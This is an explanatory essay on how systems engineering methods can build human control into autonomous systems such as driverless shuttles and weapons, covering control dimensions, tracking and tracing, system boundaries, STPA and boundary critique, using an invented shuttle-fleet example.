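# Designing autonomous systems for human control: systems engineering methods and the system boundary

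## What human control requires and what systems engineering offers

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions towards a goal without a human command for each one. Examples include driverless vehicles, hospital delivery robots and some weapons. Because these machines act between commands, the people responsible for them need other ways to direct them. Human control is people's ability to make informed choices in time to bring about or prevent the system's effects. Systems engineers design a machine together with the people, procedures and organisation around it, and their methods can help build in human control and maintain it once the machine is in use.

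Much of the vocabulary comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". States have argued over the phrase at the United Nations for years without agreeing on a definition. Engineers and philosophers have since applied it to civilian machines, especially vehicles.

An invented example shows the difficulty. A town runs twelve driverless shuttles at speeds of up to 8 metres per second. Two remote operators in one control room supervise six shuttles each, and every console has a red stop button. A shuttle runs for 30 minutes on average before it requests help, for instance because a parked lorry blocks the lane, and an operator needs 3 minutes to settle each request.

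An inspector can confirm that there is an operator in each chair and that the stop button works, but this doesn't show that anyone can stop a shuttle in time. With six shuttles, an operator receives a request roughly every six minutes and spends about half of the shift on requests. Suppose that a child runs into the road ahead of one shuttle and its automatic braking fails to react while the operator is guiding another shuttle around the lorry. Nobody is watching the picture from the first shuttle, so the button is useless. If an attentive operator takes five seconds to notice the child, understand what is happening and press the button, a shuttle at full speed still covers 40 metres before the brakes begin to act.

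Research on real systems raises the same doubts. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2023 article on roads shared by automated and ordinary vehicles, argues that merely requiring an operator in the chain is too loose a standard, because the operator often has limited information and little time, and the way a display presents its data can bias the decision. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, from 2025, adds that a person may have to supervise machines that act far faster, and in far greater numbers, than people can follow.

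In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Boardman and McNeish call human control "nominal" when an organisation includes people mainly to satisfy a policy, or to take the blame when something goes wrong, but gives them little or no power over the outcome.

The operators provide human oversight, the part of human control that consists of monitoring a running system and intervening in it. Engineers also call this supervisory control, or say that the operator is "on the loop". According to Boardman and McNeish, oversight breaks down when the communication link fails, people cannot respond fast enough, there are more machines than they can follow, or the information is too complex to take in. In such cases people may have to exercise control beforehand, making choices that shape what happens without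 anyone intervening at the moment of danger. The shuttle company can cap the speed outside a school, close a route during a street market, or programme the shuttles to halt when the video link drops.

### Six dimensions of human control

The NATO research group HFM-330 spent about four years studying what human control consists of. Its working description, as Boardman and McNeish report it, is that people have the "ability to make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems" to enable a desired effect on the environment or prevent an undesired one, whether immediate or future. An earlier NATO paper had tied control to the best possible operational outcomes. The later description puts equal weight on preventing undesired effects, and because it includes future effects, it also allows for decisions that people make long before the machine acts.

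The description rests on six dimensions, which an exploratory NATO team had worked out earlier.

| Dimension | What it measures | In the shuttle fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How many of the possible courses of action are open to the person | The console allows "stop" and "continue", but gives no way to reverse out of a junction |
| Ability to affect behaviour | What functions the person has for changing what the system does, at the time or in advance | An operator can halt a shuttle, and a manager can lower tomorrow's speed limit on one street |
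| Time | Whether the person can take in information, decide and act before it is too late | A warning 40 metres ahead of a hazard leaves five seconds at full speed, with nothing left for braking |
| Understanding of the situation | How accurate the person's picture of the surroundings is | The forward camera shows the road but not the cyclist behind a parked van |
| Understanding of the system | How well the person knows the state of the machine and the grounds for its decisions | A stationary shuttle may have detected an obstacle or lost its position, and the operator must be able to tell which |
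| Ability to predict | How well the person can foresee the system's behaviour in different circumstances | The operator knows that a shuttle will pull away by itself once the lane is clear |

Boardman and McNeish stress that these dimensions are matters of degree, which change while the system runs. An operator who has just taken over a shuttle in an unfamiliar street understands less of the situation than one who has followed it for ten minutes. Improving one dimension can also weaken another. A second camera view improves the operator's understanding but takes a few seconds to read, so adding it may leave less time to act. Strength in one dimension doesn't make up for a collapse in another. An operator who understands the situation very well and has a full set of commands still can't control the system with only half a second to use them.

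A designer can work with such a list because each row points to something an engineer might change. However, the list mostly covers what a person needs to influence the machine. It does not address whose purposes the machine should serve or whether anyone accepts responsibility for the result.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was the person's own. Someone acting under a potent drug fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and they derive two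 necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first is tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test for facts, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would still register them correctly if they were different. Across a wide range of surroundings, the shuttle must register a person in the lane if somebody is standing there, but not if nobody is. The test for reasons has the same form. If the town decided that shuttles must wait until a pedestrian has reached the kerb, their behaviour would change accordingly.

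A good score on the cases at hand does not establish that a system tracks the right property. One learning program sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but it was reacting to snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures contained. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require perfection either. A system that works with probabilities can qualify, and people may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

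*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, a 2022 article, distinguishes tracking from the usual engineering sense of control. Classic control theory concerns the causal link between a controller and the thing controlled, whereas tracking concerns how far the system's behaviour varies with the reasons and goals of its controllers. These controllers include designers, legislators and policy-makers as well as the operator. A shuttle that refuses an operator's command to cross a red light may therefore remain under meaningful human control, because it follows traffic rules set by a public authority.

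The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in the design or use of the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend this condition to ensure that somebody along the chain of design and use is able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome, as well as to help identify who is responsible after an accident.

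A system can meet one condition but not the other. Suppose the shuttles behave as the town wishes on their present route in ordinary weather. The engineers know that the sensors perform badly in heavy snow, but think the company should decide whether to run the shuttles in snow. The company's managers accept that the decision is theirs, but believe the shuttles can cope with snow. The shuttles track the relevant reasons in ordinary weather, but tracing fails in all weather, because no single person both knows the limit and feels responsible for it. The case follows one in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in which programmers understand a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it and overestimate the weapon.

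The reverse case is closer to the huskies. A chief engineer has all the test data, is trained to interpret them, and fully accepts that she is accountable for the fleet. Nobody has yet noticed that the detection software has learned to recognise pedestrians partly by the painted stripes of a crossing. Tracing holds because she can find this out and knows that it is her duty to do so. Tracking fails because the shuttle may not stop for a person who steps out between two crossings, even though the reason to stop is the same.

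Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway for an unlawful attack. Because the weapon follows her reasons and the attack is traceable to her, the weapon is under meaningful human control, even though the attack is a crime. This result separates whether people are in control from how they use that control, though some critics may find it uncomfortable.

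The conditions also create duties before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before entering the cockpit, the pilot ought to check that the working environment will let him do what he may have to do, or have somebody check for him. Designers ought to make that check reasonably easy. For a shuttle operator, it might be a two-minute test of video, brakes and radio at the start of a shift. If the designers provide no way to run that test, a later failure may trace back to them rather than to the operator.

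Together, the two conditions define meaningful human control as human control sufficient for the system to respond to human reasons, and for people to trace its actions to someone who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Much of this depends on staffing, training and the allocation of duties, so engineers cannot achieve it by designing only the vehicle.

### Systems theory, systems thinking and systems engineering

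Systems theory, systems thinking and systems engineering are related but distinct. Systems theory is the interdisciplinary study of organised, complex systems of any kind, from cells to armies. In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) argues for examining design and military operations together. He describes a system as a connected group of parts that vary with one another, with an architecture, a purpose and a context that alters it. Systems thinking is the habit of seeing things as systems. For example, a manager who hears that an operator pressed a button late is using systems thinking if she asks how many requests were waiting at the time. Systems engineering applies systems theory to the design, management and deployment of things that people build. It developed in the defence sector and draws on risk analysis,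 organisational studies, project management and the technical disciplines.

*INSIGHT* (2026), the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), prints the broad definition of systems engineering that the council's journal uses, an "interdisciplinary approach and means to enable the realization of successful systems", where success means high quality, cost-effectiveness and trustworthiness in meeting customer requirements. INCOSE's formal definition also covers the use and retirement of a system. Because the shuttle company is a customer and the child in the road is not, her interest in somebody being able to stop the shuttle enters the design only if someone writes it into the requirements. Umbrello therefore holds that designers must consider everyone whom the system may affect, and their values.

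Systems engineers rely on three ideas that bear directly on human control. The first is emergence. The international standard for life-cycle processes, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 (revised in 2023), defines a system as an arrangement of parts that together show a behaviour or meaning which the individual parts do not. Much of systems engineering consists of arranging parts so that their emergent behaviour is welcome, but emergence can also destroy control without any part failing. Suppose an operator passes every test while supervising one shuttle, and is then given six. A cloudburst disrupts the sensors of four shuttles at once. If the operator takes their requests in turn, the last shuttle waits nine minutes for attention. The operator has lost control of the fleet for those nine minutes, even though the sensors reported their uncertainty correctly and the operator worked at the normal pace. Boardman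 and McNeish warn that, at a larger scale, people may control each system individually but lose control of the systems in combination.

Feedback, the second idea, is information about effects that returns to whoever gives the commands, so that the next command can depend on what the last one did. The video picture is feedback that arrives within a second, and without it the operator cannot see what a command did. A monthly review of near misses is slower feedback. It may lead the company to lower a speed limit, and without it the company will repeat its mistakes. Feedback can also make matters worse. An operator who falls behind may start clearing requests too quickly; some shuttles then pull away into the same obstruction and send a second request, which lengthens the queue.

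Both ideas would be of limited use if engineers applied them only during design rather than throughout the system's life cycle. The 15288 standard lets each organisation choose its own life cycle stages, but a common division has six. For the shuttles, the town first decides what it needs and who will supervise the vehicles (concept). Engineers then design and test vehicles and consoles (development), and a manufacturer builds them (production). The company carries passengers (utilisation) while technicians repair the vehicles and update the software (support), until the fleet leaves the road (retirement). Utilisation and support overlap, and engineers may have to return to development for a large software update.

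A coarser division into two stages is enough for most purposes. The design stage comprises all the work before the system is put to use, from concept to acceptance. The operational stage comprises planning a use of the system, running it, changing it and reviewing what it did, and it ends when the system retires. The cycle that the NATO group adopted divides the operational stage further. Boardman and McNeish list training and mission planning, execution, and debrief as separate stages, surrounded by law, policy and organisational culture, and they expect users to repeat the cycle. People can gain or lose control at every stage. For example, the company may weaken control in the third year of service by giving each operator two more shuttles, even if the vehicles themselves don't change.

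### Control as a constraint or as an objective

Engineers often say that they optimise a system over its life cycle. Umbrello speaks of optimising "equifinality", a system's ability to reach the same end by different routes. When several designs would all carry the passengers, someone has to choose among them, and the choice involves several aims: low cost, short journeys, few accidents and human control. No design is likely to be best on all of them, so optimising means stating how the aims combine. Human control can enter that statement in two ways.

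A designer can treat human control as a constraint or as an objective. Let *x* be a design, *C(x)* its cost and *H(x)* a measure of human control. If control is a constraint, every acceptable design must reach a minimum level *h*, and the designer looks for the *x* with the lowest *C(x)* that satisfies *H(x) ≥ h*. If control is an objective, it is one good among others, and the designer looks for the *x* that maximizes *w·H(x) − C(x)*, where the weight *w* is how much cost the designer will accept for one more unit of control.

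Treating control as a constraint and treating it as an objective can lead to the same design for years, then to different ones. Suppose that trials measure control as the share of staged emergencies in which an operator stops the shuttle in time. One operator for all twelve shuttles manages 80 per cent, two manage 94 and three manage 98. Under a constraint of 90 per cent, the company hires two operators, the cheapest arrangement that passes. If the company instead treats control as an objective and values each percentage point at a tenth of an operator's wage, one operator scores 8 − 1 = 7, two score 9.4 − 2 = 7.4 and three score 9.8 − 3 = 6.8, so it again hires two. Then wages double, while the value of a percentage point in money stays the same and so falls to a twentieth of a wage. The scores become 3, 2.7 and 1.9, and the best design has one operator. The failure rate in emergencies has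 risen from 6 to 20 per cent because wages rose, although nobody decided that 80 per cent was acceptable. Under the constraint, the company would still employ two operators, or would have to conclude that it could not afford to run the shuttles.

There are good reasons to treat human control as a constraint, a minimum that every design must meet. Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as a statement that is testable or measurable and "necessary for product or process acceptability", so a design that fails to meet one is unacceptable however cheap it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions rather than as merits to weigh against others. A minimum also suits the legal and ethical motives for control, because a pedestrian's claim not to be run over does not weaken when labour costs rise.

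Boardman and McNeish note that organisations also want human control because it makes a system perform better, and for that purpose it is reasonable to trade control against cost. If a second camera view shortens the average delay by ten seconds, the company can reasonably weigh that gain against the price of the camera. Treating control purely as a constraint also has weaknesses. It gives no credit for exceeding the minimum, so the 98 per cent that three operators achieve counts no more than the minimum would, and a designer under cost pressure will settle just above it. Somebody must also justify the minimum, and the right level will differ between a shuttle in a pedestrian zone and one on a fenced track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise expect more responsiveness from a robot in healthcare than from one in a shop.

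It is probably more defensible to set a minimum for each dimension of control on which safety depends, and to allow trade-offs only above it. The wording of each minimum then matters a great deal. The control room described at the outset satisfies the constraint "Each console shall have a stop button." If the constraint is instead "An operator shall stop the shuttle before it reaches the obstacle in at least 90 per cent of staged emergencies", the company can meet it only by attending to screens, staffing, radio links and brakes together. That requires an analysis that treats all four as open to change, which depends on where the engineers have drawn the system boundary.

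## Drawing the system boundary and placing people in it

The system boundary separates what an analysis models and designs from what it treats as given. An engineer who works on a whole shuttle service can ask for a third operator in the control room, but one who works only on the brakes has to accept the staffing as it is. The boundary does not have to follow a physical edge. A glossary for one of the Eclipse Foundation's open-source software projects calls it an "arbitrary construct" that may indicate only a division of responsibility.

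People can choose where to draw the system boundary, but a poor choice can leave a danger that nobody examines. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Defining system scope*, anything outside the system definition is not covered by the assurance process, in which engineers show that a system is safe enough, and becomes somebody else's responsibility. The guidance page's section for practical advice on drawing the boundary contains only the words "To be determined".

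Engineers call the system they are analysing the system of interest. Its environment is everything outside the boundary that affects it or that it affects, including other systems. Enabling systems support the system of interest at some stage of its life without taking part in its work, like the simulator on which shuttle operators train. Interoperating systems work alongside it, like a traffic light that transmits its signals to the shuttles. *In or Out?* (Skrzypczak and Kolligs, 2024), a presentation on modelling the operators of military vehicles, lists both among the external entities against which engineers set the boundary. An enabling system can matter to human control as much as any part of the vehicle. For example, if the simulator never presents two emergencies at once, operators will have to handle that situation for the first time on the road.

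### From losses to a boundary

Engineers can draw the system boundary in four steps. They name the losses to prevent, list everyone and everything that could cause or prevent those losses, decide which of these to model, and record what they assume about the rest. Starting with losses rather than with the machine makes engineers less likely to overlook people.

For the first step, Nancy Leveson and John Thomas describe a short procedure in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding how a system can become dangerous. The analysts identify the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss unacceptable to that stakeholder. Passengers want to arrive unhurt, so one loss is death or injury. The town wants a working bus service, so another is the loss of transport. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components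 or causes, such as "brake failure" or "human error", in a loss. An analyst who writes "the operator fails to press the button" has chosen where to look for causes before doing the analysis.

The list from the second step has no boundary yet. In the case of the child who runs into the road, the list includes the sensors, the braking software, the brakes, the radio link and the operator. It also includes the manager who gave each operator six shuttles, the supplier who wrote the detection software, the lorry driver whose vehicle is keeping the operator busy, and the town officials who allow lorries to unload there.

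People are harder to list than components because the same person may do several different things for an autonomous system. In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009) distinguish seven human roles and say that an analysis that ignores any one of them will miss part of the safety risk.

| Role | What the person contributes | In the shuttle fleet |
|---|---|---|
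| Safety function | Stands by and intervenes when something goes wrong | The operator presses stop when automatic braking fails |
| Doing what the machine cannot | Supplies a capability that engineers have not managed to automate | The operator guides a shuttle around a parked lorry |
| General intelligence | Interprets procedures, and improvises when none fits | The operator realises that a police officer's wave means "turn back" |
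| Mediator and liaison | Translates between the machine and other people, and interprets its state for them | The operator tells a fire crew whether a stationary shuttle is about to move |
| Maintainer | Inspects and repairs the machine | A technician realigns a sensor |
| Peer | Shares the space with the machine, so that each has to predict the other | A cyclist judges whether a shuttle will give way |
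| Rescuer | Recovers a machine that can no longer move | A driver tows a shuttle out of a junction |

Some of these roles carry risks that engineers tend to overlook. A person who serves as a safety function must be reliable, and somebody must produce evidence of that reliability. Alexander and colleagues find that discussions of autonomous systems often neglect this point. In nuclear and chemical plants, operators struggle to stay alert through long quiet periods and then have to intervene without enough practice. The role of rescuer can be fatal, as it was for a British Army officer who died in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a downed drone.

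Having people as peers can restrict what the machine may do. A car alone on a road could safely use either side, but two-way traffic is safe only if everybody keeps to the same side. A shuttle may likewise have to avoid manoeuvres that would be safe if it were alone, because cyclists could not predict them.

Engineers can also misjudge what people already do. Alexander and colleagues recount research on the paper strips that air-traffic controllers use to track flights. An experiment found few problems when controllers worked without the strips for a short time. A separate qualitative study uncovered various ways they used the strips over longer periods, which the experiment did not address. Watching operators at work is therefore part of making the list. It also shows when people step outside their official roles, as Alexander and colleagues expect anyone under pressure to do.

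In the third step, the analysts decide what to model. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts "over which the system designers have some control". In their example of a nuclear power station, engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say in where the nearest city is, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes. An escape is a hazard, meaning a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. For the shuttle fleet, a hazard might be that a shuttle is moving towards a person and nobody can stop it in time. The company has a lot of control over this hazard, even though it cannot control whether a child runs into the road.

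There is also a case for keeping the boundary small, because every additional element makes the analysis longer and harder to check. Alexander and colleagues want engineers to begin without pure safety features, including any operator needed only for safety, and to give people duties once the need is clear. This guards against the habit of answering every hazard by saying that the operator will prevent it.

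The fourth step is to write down what the analysis assumes about everything outside the system boundary. Each assumption should be specific enough that someone could tell if it became false. For example, "The network delivers a stop command within half a second in 999 of 1,000 attempts" is more useful than "The mobile network is reliable", because the company can measure the delay. At full speed, half a second adds 4 metres to the stopping distance. The record should also name whoever is responsible for keeping the assumption true.

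Without such a record, two organisations can rely on the same safety margin. A vehicle with no driver on board puts one fewer person at risk, and designers may use that margin once, for example to accept a less reliable component. Alexander and colleagues suspect that people try to use it repeatedly. The mistake is easy to make when each organisation draws its own boundary. The supplier may use the margin to justify a cheaper sensor while the company uses it to justify fewer operators, and each analysis looks sound by itself.

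### Four boundaries around the same fleet

The shuttle company could draw the system boundary around the vehicle, the vehicle and its operator, the company, or the company together with regulators, suppliers and road users. The last column of the table gives a rough measure of the work each analysis requires. An analysis with *n* elements has *n(n − 1)/2* possible pairs, and somebody has to consider whether each pair interacts in a way that matters.

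| Boundary | Failures of control that become visible | Failures that vanish | Elements and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The software misses a pedestrian, or the brakes respond late to a stop command | The operator never sends the command | 6 elements, 15 pairs |
| Vehicle and operator | The operator needs five seconds to react, or misreads the display | The operator is busy with another shuttle | 8 elements, 28 pairs |
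| Operating company | Managers assign too many shuttles to each operator, or put an untrained substitute on the night shift | A supplier's update changes how the shuttles behave | 12 elements, 66 pairs |
| Company, regulators, suppliers and road users | Drivers learn that shuttles always yield and cut in front of them | Small technical faults, if the team has no time left for detail | 20 elements, 190 pairs |

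An analysis of the vehicle alone suits the supplier, who can test braking on a track without consulting anyone in the control room. The stop command then appears only as a signal from outside the system. If the engineers assume that this signal always arrives in time, they have not designed for human control.

The second boundary corresponds to what Alexander and colleagues call the Combined Autonomous System, which consists of the machine, its control interface and one responsible operator. They pair it with a set of expected scenarios, which limit the environment to what the system must respond to. From the outside, the combined system is indistinguishable from an equivalent crewed vehicle, so engineers can start from the same top-level requirements and treat autonomy as a matter of internal design. Having one responsible operator also fits laws and institutions that expect one identifiable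 person to be in charge.

Alexander and colleagues rate this approach as no more than adequate. When the model contains one operator, investigators have only one place to put the blame, and they may stop looking once they find that the operator pressed the button too late. In a model of one shuttle from the fleet and its operator, for example, the operator never has to attend to anything else. In the real control room there are five other shuttles, each of which needs three minutes of attention in about every 33, so together they occupy the operator for up to 45 per cent of the time. An investigator whose model leaves out those five shuttles will probably mistake a staffing problem for inattention.

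Skrzypczak and Kolligs modelled an imaginary battle tank twice, once with the crew outside the system boundary and once with the crew inside. Leaving the crew outside worked for a crew of three with an automatic ammunition loader, because the gunner interacted with the loader through the tank's equipment. With a human loader, two people outside the system had to cooperate, and the modellers had to return to an earlier stage to define what passed between them. Placing the crew inside made the layout and division of roles clearer and supported more design options, including greater autonomy. The comparison used a partial model and did not assess performance, so it shows what modellers can describe rather than which tank would work better. A model of the control room that leaves the operators outside could likewise fail to define an exchange between them, such as one operator handing a shuttle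 to the other by calling across the desk.

At the third boundary, the number of shuttles per operator becomes something the company can change, along with training, shift patterns and speed limits. Events outside the company can still undo its decisions. Suppose the town permits more deliveries along the route, and each shuttle now runs for 20 minutes instead of 30 before it needs help. Operators then spend roughly 70 per cent of their shift on requests, up from about half, even though the company has changed nothing. Only the fourth boundary includes the delivery permits.

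Alexander and colleagues prefer such whole-system models, in which both people and machines have responsibilities, capabilities and constraints. These models replace the single question of where humans belong with many smaller questions about who does what. Alexander and colleagues explain that engineers seldom build them because the work requires knowledge of several fields, while most engineers have experience in one, and because familiar tools such as fault trees work poorly for systems that change over time. When they wrote, they could not point to a textbook for beginners. The *STPA Handbook* has since partly filled that gap, though Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, estimates that proper training takes about 40 hours of practical instruction.

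Training is only part of the effort. With 100 hours, a team could spend more than six hours on each pair of elements at the narrowest boundary, but only about half an hour at the widest. Suppliers may also refuse to disclose how their software works. A wide boundary can therefore make an analysis seem complete when most of the boxes on the diagram contain guesses.

### The objection from sociotechnical systems

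Systems engineers have long advised including whatever the designers can influence inside the system boundary. Philosophers at Delft University of Technology argue that this approach fits sociotechnical systems badly, because people and institutions are essential to them but don't behave like designed components. *Modelling infrastructures as socio-technical systems* (Ottens, Franssen and colleagues, 2006) directs this criticism at the concept of a system in the engineering standard IEEE 1220, using intelligent transport systems as an example.

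Technology can influence law, but standard texts tend to treat a law only as a constraint that rules out some designs. European electricity companies built power lines across borders so that countries could support one another when local supply failed. Those lines later helped to justify an international electricity market. The resulting trade changed the flows of current for which engineers had designed the grid, so an engineer who had treated the law as fixed would have predicted those flows incorrectly.

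Adding laws and people to the model may not be enough. Engineers usually describe a function as a predictable relation between inputs and outputs, and divide a system's function among its parts. A brake fits this description because a given pressure produces a given deceleration. A law works through people's expectations and intentions, so one company may comply with it while another looks for ways around it. Operators fit the description only as far as training and instructions make their behaviour predictable.

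*Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems* (Kroes, Franssen and colleagues, 2004) proposes a broader rule, that a system should include anything that is necessary for its intended function and can be an object of design. Under this rule, an aeroplane includes its pilot, and civil aviation includes licensing bodies, insurers and regulations as well. Without them, it would be hard to say what makes civil aviation one system, because no obvious technical relation connects a runway with a booking system.

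The rule still leaves some people outside. Kroes and colleagues place a pilot inside the system because the pilot performs a task that an autopilot could take over. Passengers are outside because, as users, they give the system its purpose, and it would be absurd to replace them with automatic passengers. Designers and those who set norms for them traditionally fall outside too. A person who works within the system and also changes it is harder to place. For example, if shuttle operators agree among themselves to clear certain requests without checking the rear camera, they have redesigned part of the service without an engineer's approval.

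Kroes and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is limited because it requires a clear function, which large sociotechnical systems often lack. The people concerned with an airport, for example, disagree about what it is for, and usually none of them can impose an answer on the rest. The town might see the shuttles as a cheaper bus service, while the company that runs them might see them as a demonstration for investors.

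Engineering methods can handle institutions to some extent, although the objection is right that this is difficult. Leveson (2003) applied STPA to the organisational and social parts of a public water system, and used the analysis to guide the design instead of checking a finished one. Her models included operating procedures and management controls as well as hardware and software. *Designing socio-technical systems* (Bots and van Daalen, 2012) describes a master's programme at Delft itself that teaches students to design technical systems, institutions and decision-making processes together. The students find it difficult, which supports a more modest version of the objection.

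Designers can also keep people in control of a system without predicting how everyone in it will behave. The shuttle company cannot foresee every shortcut its operators will invent, but it can programme the console to show the rear view before accepting a command to continue, and its managers can review a sample of cleared requests each week. Both measures limit the effects of shortcuts, even if the company does not know why operators take them.

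Starting from losses helps with the disagreement over purpose. The town and the company may differ about what the shuttles are for and still agree that the shuttles must not kill anyone. However, this agreement will not extend to every loss. A taxi driver may consider losing customers unacceptable, but the people in the control room are unlikely to list that as a loss.

The objection still applies to the phrase "some control", because the answer depends on whose control the analysts mean. The vehicle supplier controls the software, the company controls staffing, and the town controls the loading bays. If each draws its boundary around its own powers, the boundaries will reproduce the existing division of labour. Kroes and colleagues warn that this division may be part of the problem. *Socio-Technical Systems*, a paper on making the social side of engineering easier to describe, adds that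 engineers may treat that side as incidental or as work for other specialists. This could leave nobody responsible for the connection between delivery permits and the operators' workload.

### Who draws the line, and who lives with it

The systems theorist Werner Ulrich developed boundary critique to examine such choices. In *Critical Systems Heuristics*, Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) start from the point that every description of a system leaves something out. Once people act on a description, its selectivity becomes partiality, because the resulting system serves some people better than others. Ulrich and Reynolds use twelve questions, three for each of four sources of influence, to make the selection explicit.

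| Source of influence | The three questions | A likely answer for the shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? What is the purpose? What measures success? | Passengers benefit from cheap transport, and the company counts punctual journeys |
| Control | Who decides? What resources do they control? What lies outside their control? | The company decides on staffing and treats street layout as given |
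| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? What knowledge is relevant? What gives assurance of success? | Vehicle engineers advise, and the company relies on the supplier's tests |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people who suffer harm but have no part in the system? What chance do they have to express their interests and free themselves from its worldview? How can people reconcile differing worldviews? | Nobody speaks for pedestrians, who can only send a complaint to the company |

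Analysts ask each question twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be. The company may say that the street layout is outside its control. When asked whether it ought to be, the company might admit that it could request a different place for the loading bay. The analysts would then consider the bay's location instead of treating it as a fixed feature of the environment.

The first nine questions concern people involved in the system, and the last three concern people who are affected by it but not involved. Ulrich and Reynolds call anyone who represents the affected people a "witness". For the shuttles, a witness might be a parents' group from the school, which could point out that the company counts on-time journeys but not the times when a child had to jump back.

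People placed inside the system boundary may still have no say in the system's design. Skrzypczak and Kolligs note that placing the crew inside the tank's boundary may lead engineers to pay less attention to the crew as stakeholders. The shuttle company could likewise model its operators' reaction times in detail without ever asking them whether six shuttles are too many, even though they would bear the consequences of that decision.

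Boundary critique does not supply a correct boundary. According to i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022), no methodology can claim to know the right answers, and choosing a boundary for practical action is a matter of legitimacy rather than validity. This seems right about values but less convincing about facts. Engineers can measure whether a radio delay lengthens the stopping distance, but they cannot settle by measurement whether pedestrians should wait longer so that the shuttles can keep to their timetable. The company has an obvious interest in the answer to that second question.

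The twelve questions also have no effect unless somebody with authority has to respond to them. A company can hold a public meeting, record every concern and leave the design unchanged. For a service on public streets, the town could withhold a permit until the company gives written reasons for each exclusion that a witness disputes. The engineers would still need to settle on a boundary and start work, but people outside it would know what the company had left out and whom to challenge.

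### The operator, the company and society in one diagram

The narrow boundaries offer detail but miss influences that the widest one takes in. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) try to connect the two. They start from a diagram that safety specialists in the chemical industry developed for critical events. It is shaped like a bow tie, with the event at the knot, whatever leads up to it on the left and whatever limits its consequences on the right. Flemisch and colleagues use the diagram to design systems as well as to study accidents, and they surround the human–machine pair with further layers: groups of cooperating systems, organisations, societies and the global environment.

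In a bow-tie diagram for the shuttles, the knot could be the few seconds in which the child is in the road and the automatic brakes have not yet reacted. On the left, in the innermost layer, the operator is busy with another vehicle. In the organisational layer, a manager has assigned six shuttles to each operator, and in the societal layer, a regulator has allowed remote supervision on that basis. On the right, the operator calls an ambulance, the company halts the fleet, and the regulator reviews the rules. Any new rule then goes on the left of the next diagram.

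Analysts may enlarge one layer and shrink the others, but Flemisch and colleagues ask them never to remove the connections to the rest. A reasonable compromise for the shuttle company is to analyse its vehicles, operators and management in detail and represent the supplier, the town, the regulator and other road users as single boxes, recording the assumptions made about each. If delivery permits turn out to strongly affect the operators' workload, the analysts can examine the town in more detail.

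The same arrangement helps to show whether the people who are blamed had the power to control the situation. Flemisch and colleagues hold that people should be accountable for a situation only if they have enough ability, authority and autonomy to control it. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people take the blame for a machine they had no real ability to control. An operator with six shuttles could end up in that position. Including the manager and the regulator on the same diagram makes it easier to see who had the power to reduce the number of shuttles.

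Flemisch and colleagues suggest extending the boundary up to the scale beyond which analysts expect no substantial effects, but they recommend keeping a box even for outer space, which seems excessive for twelve shuttles. A solar storm can disturb the satellite signals a vehicle uses to find its position, but one recorded assumption would cover that. The rule's greater weakness is that it depends on what analysts expect. An influence that nobody suspects stays outside the boundary, and some analysts have discovered such an influence only through an accident.

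People in the outer layers mostly exercise control beforehand, which Flemisch and colleagues call indirect control, so including them does not mean that they can replace the operator. For example, organisations and societies write military rules of engagement, soldiers learn them or engineers build them into machines, and a court may judge the outcome afterwards. As delay and complexity grow, the effects become harder to predict, until most of the people concerned would no longer call it control. A speed cap outside the school takes effect on a shuttle's next journey, and the company can check that it works. A national rule on remote supervision may take years to reach the control room, passing through several organisations that each interpret it differently.

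## Deciding which controls belong to design and which to operation

Once managers, suppliers and public authorities are part of the analysis, somebody has to decide which of them will control what, and when. The shuttle company wants its vehicles to pass the school slowly. Engineers can write a speed cap into the software, a manager can enter one in each morning's route plan, or the operators can watch that street and slow the shuttles themselves. A cap in the software keeps working when the operators are busy. But it also slows the shuttles at midnight, and it won't slow them near a park across town when the school holds its sports day there.

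In a 2021 paper on autonomous weapons, Umbrello gives a general argument for dividing control between design and operation. He uses it to dispute the view that a "fully autonomous" weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without human supervision, is inherently out of human control.

### Planning, design and greater autonomy

Umbrello starts from the limits that armed forces place on everyone they send into action. Before an attack, planners settle the target, the area, the weapon and how much harm to civilians they will accept. An autonomous weapon would work within the same limits, so its autonomy would never be "full" in the sense of choosing its own goals. Schraagen (2024) reaches a similar view from human factors research. Herbert Simon argued that people have only "bounded rationality", and Schraagen holds that machines likewise have only "bounded autonomy", which makes human control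 over them possible.

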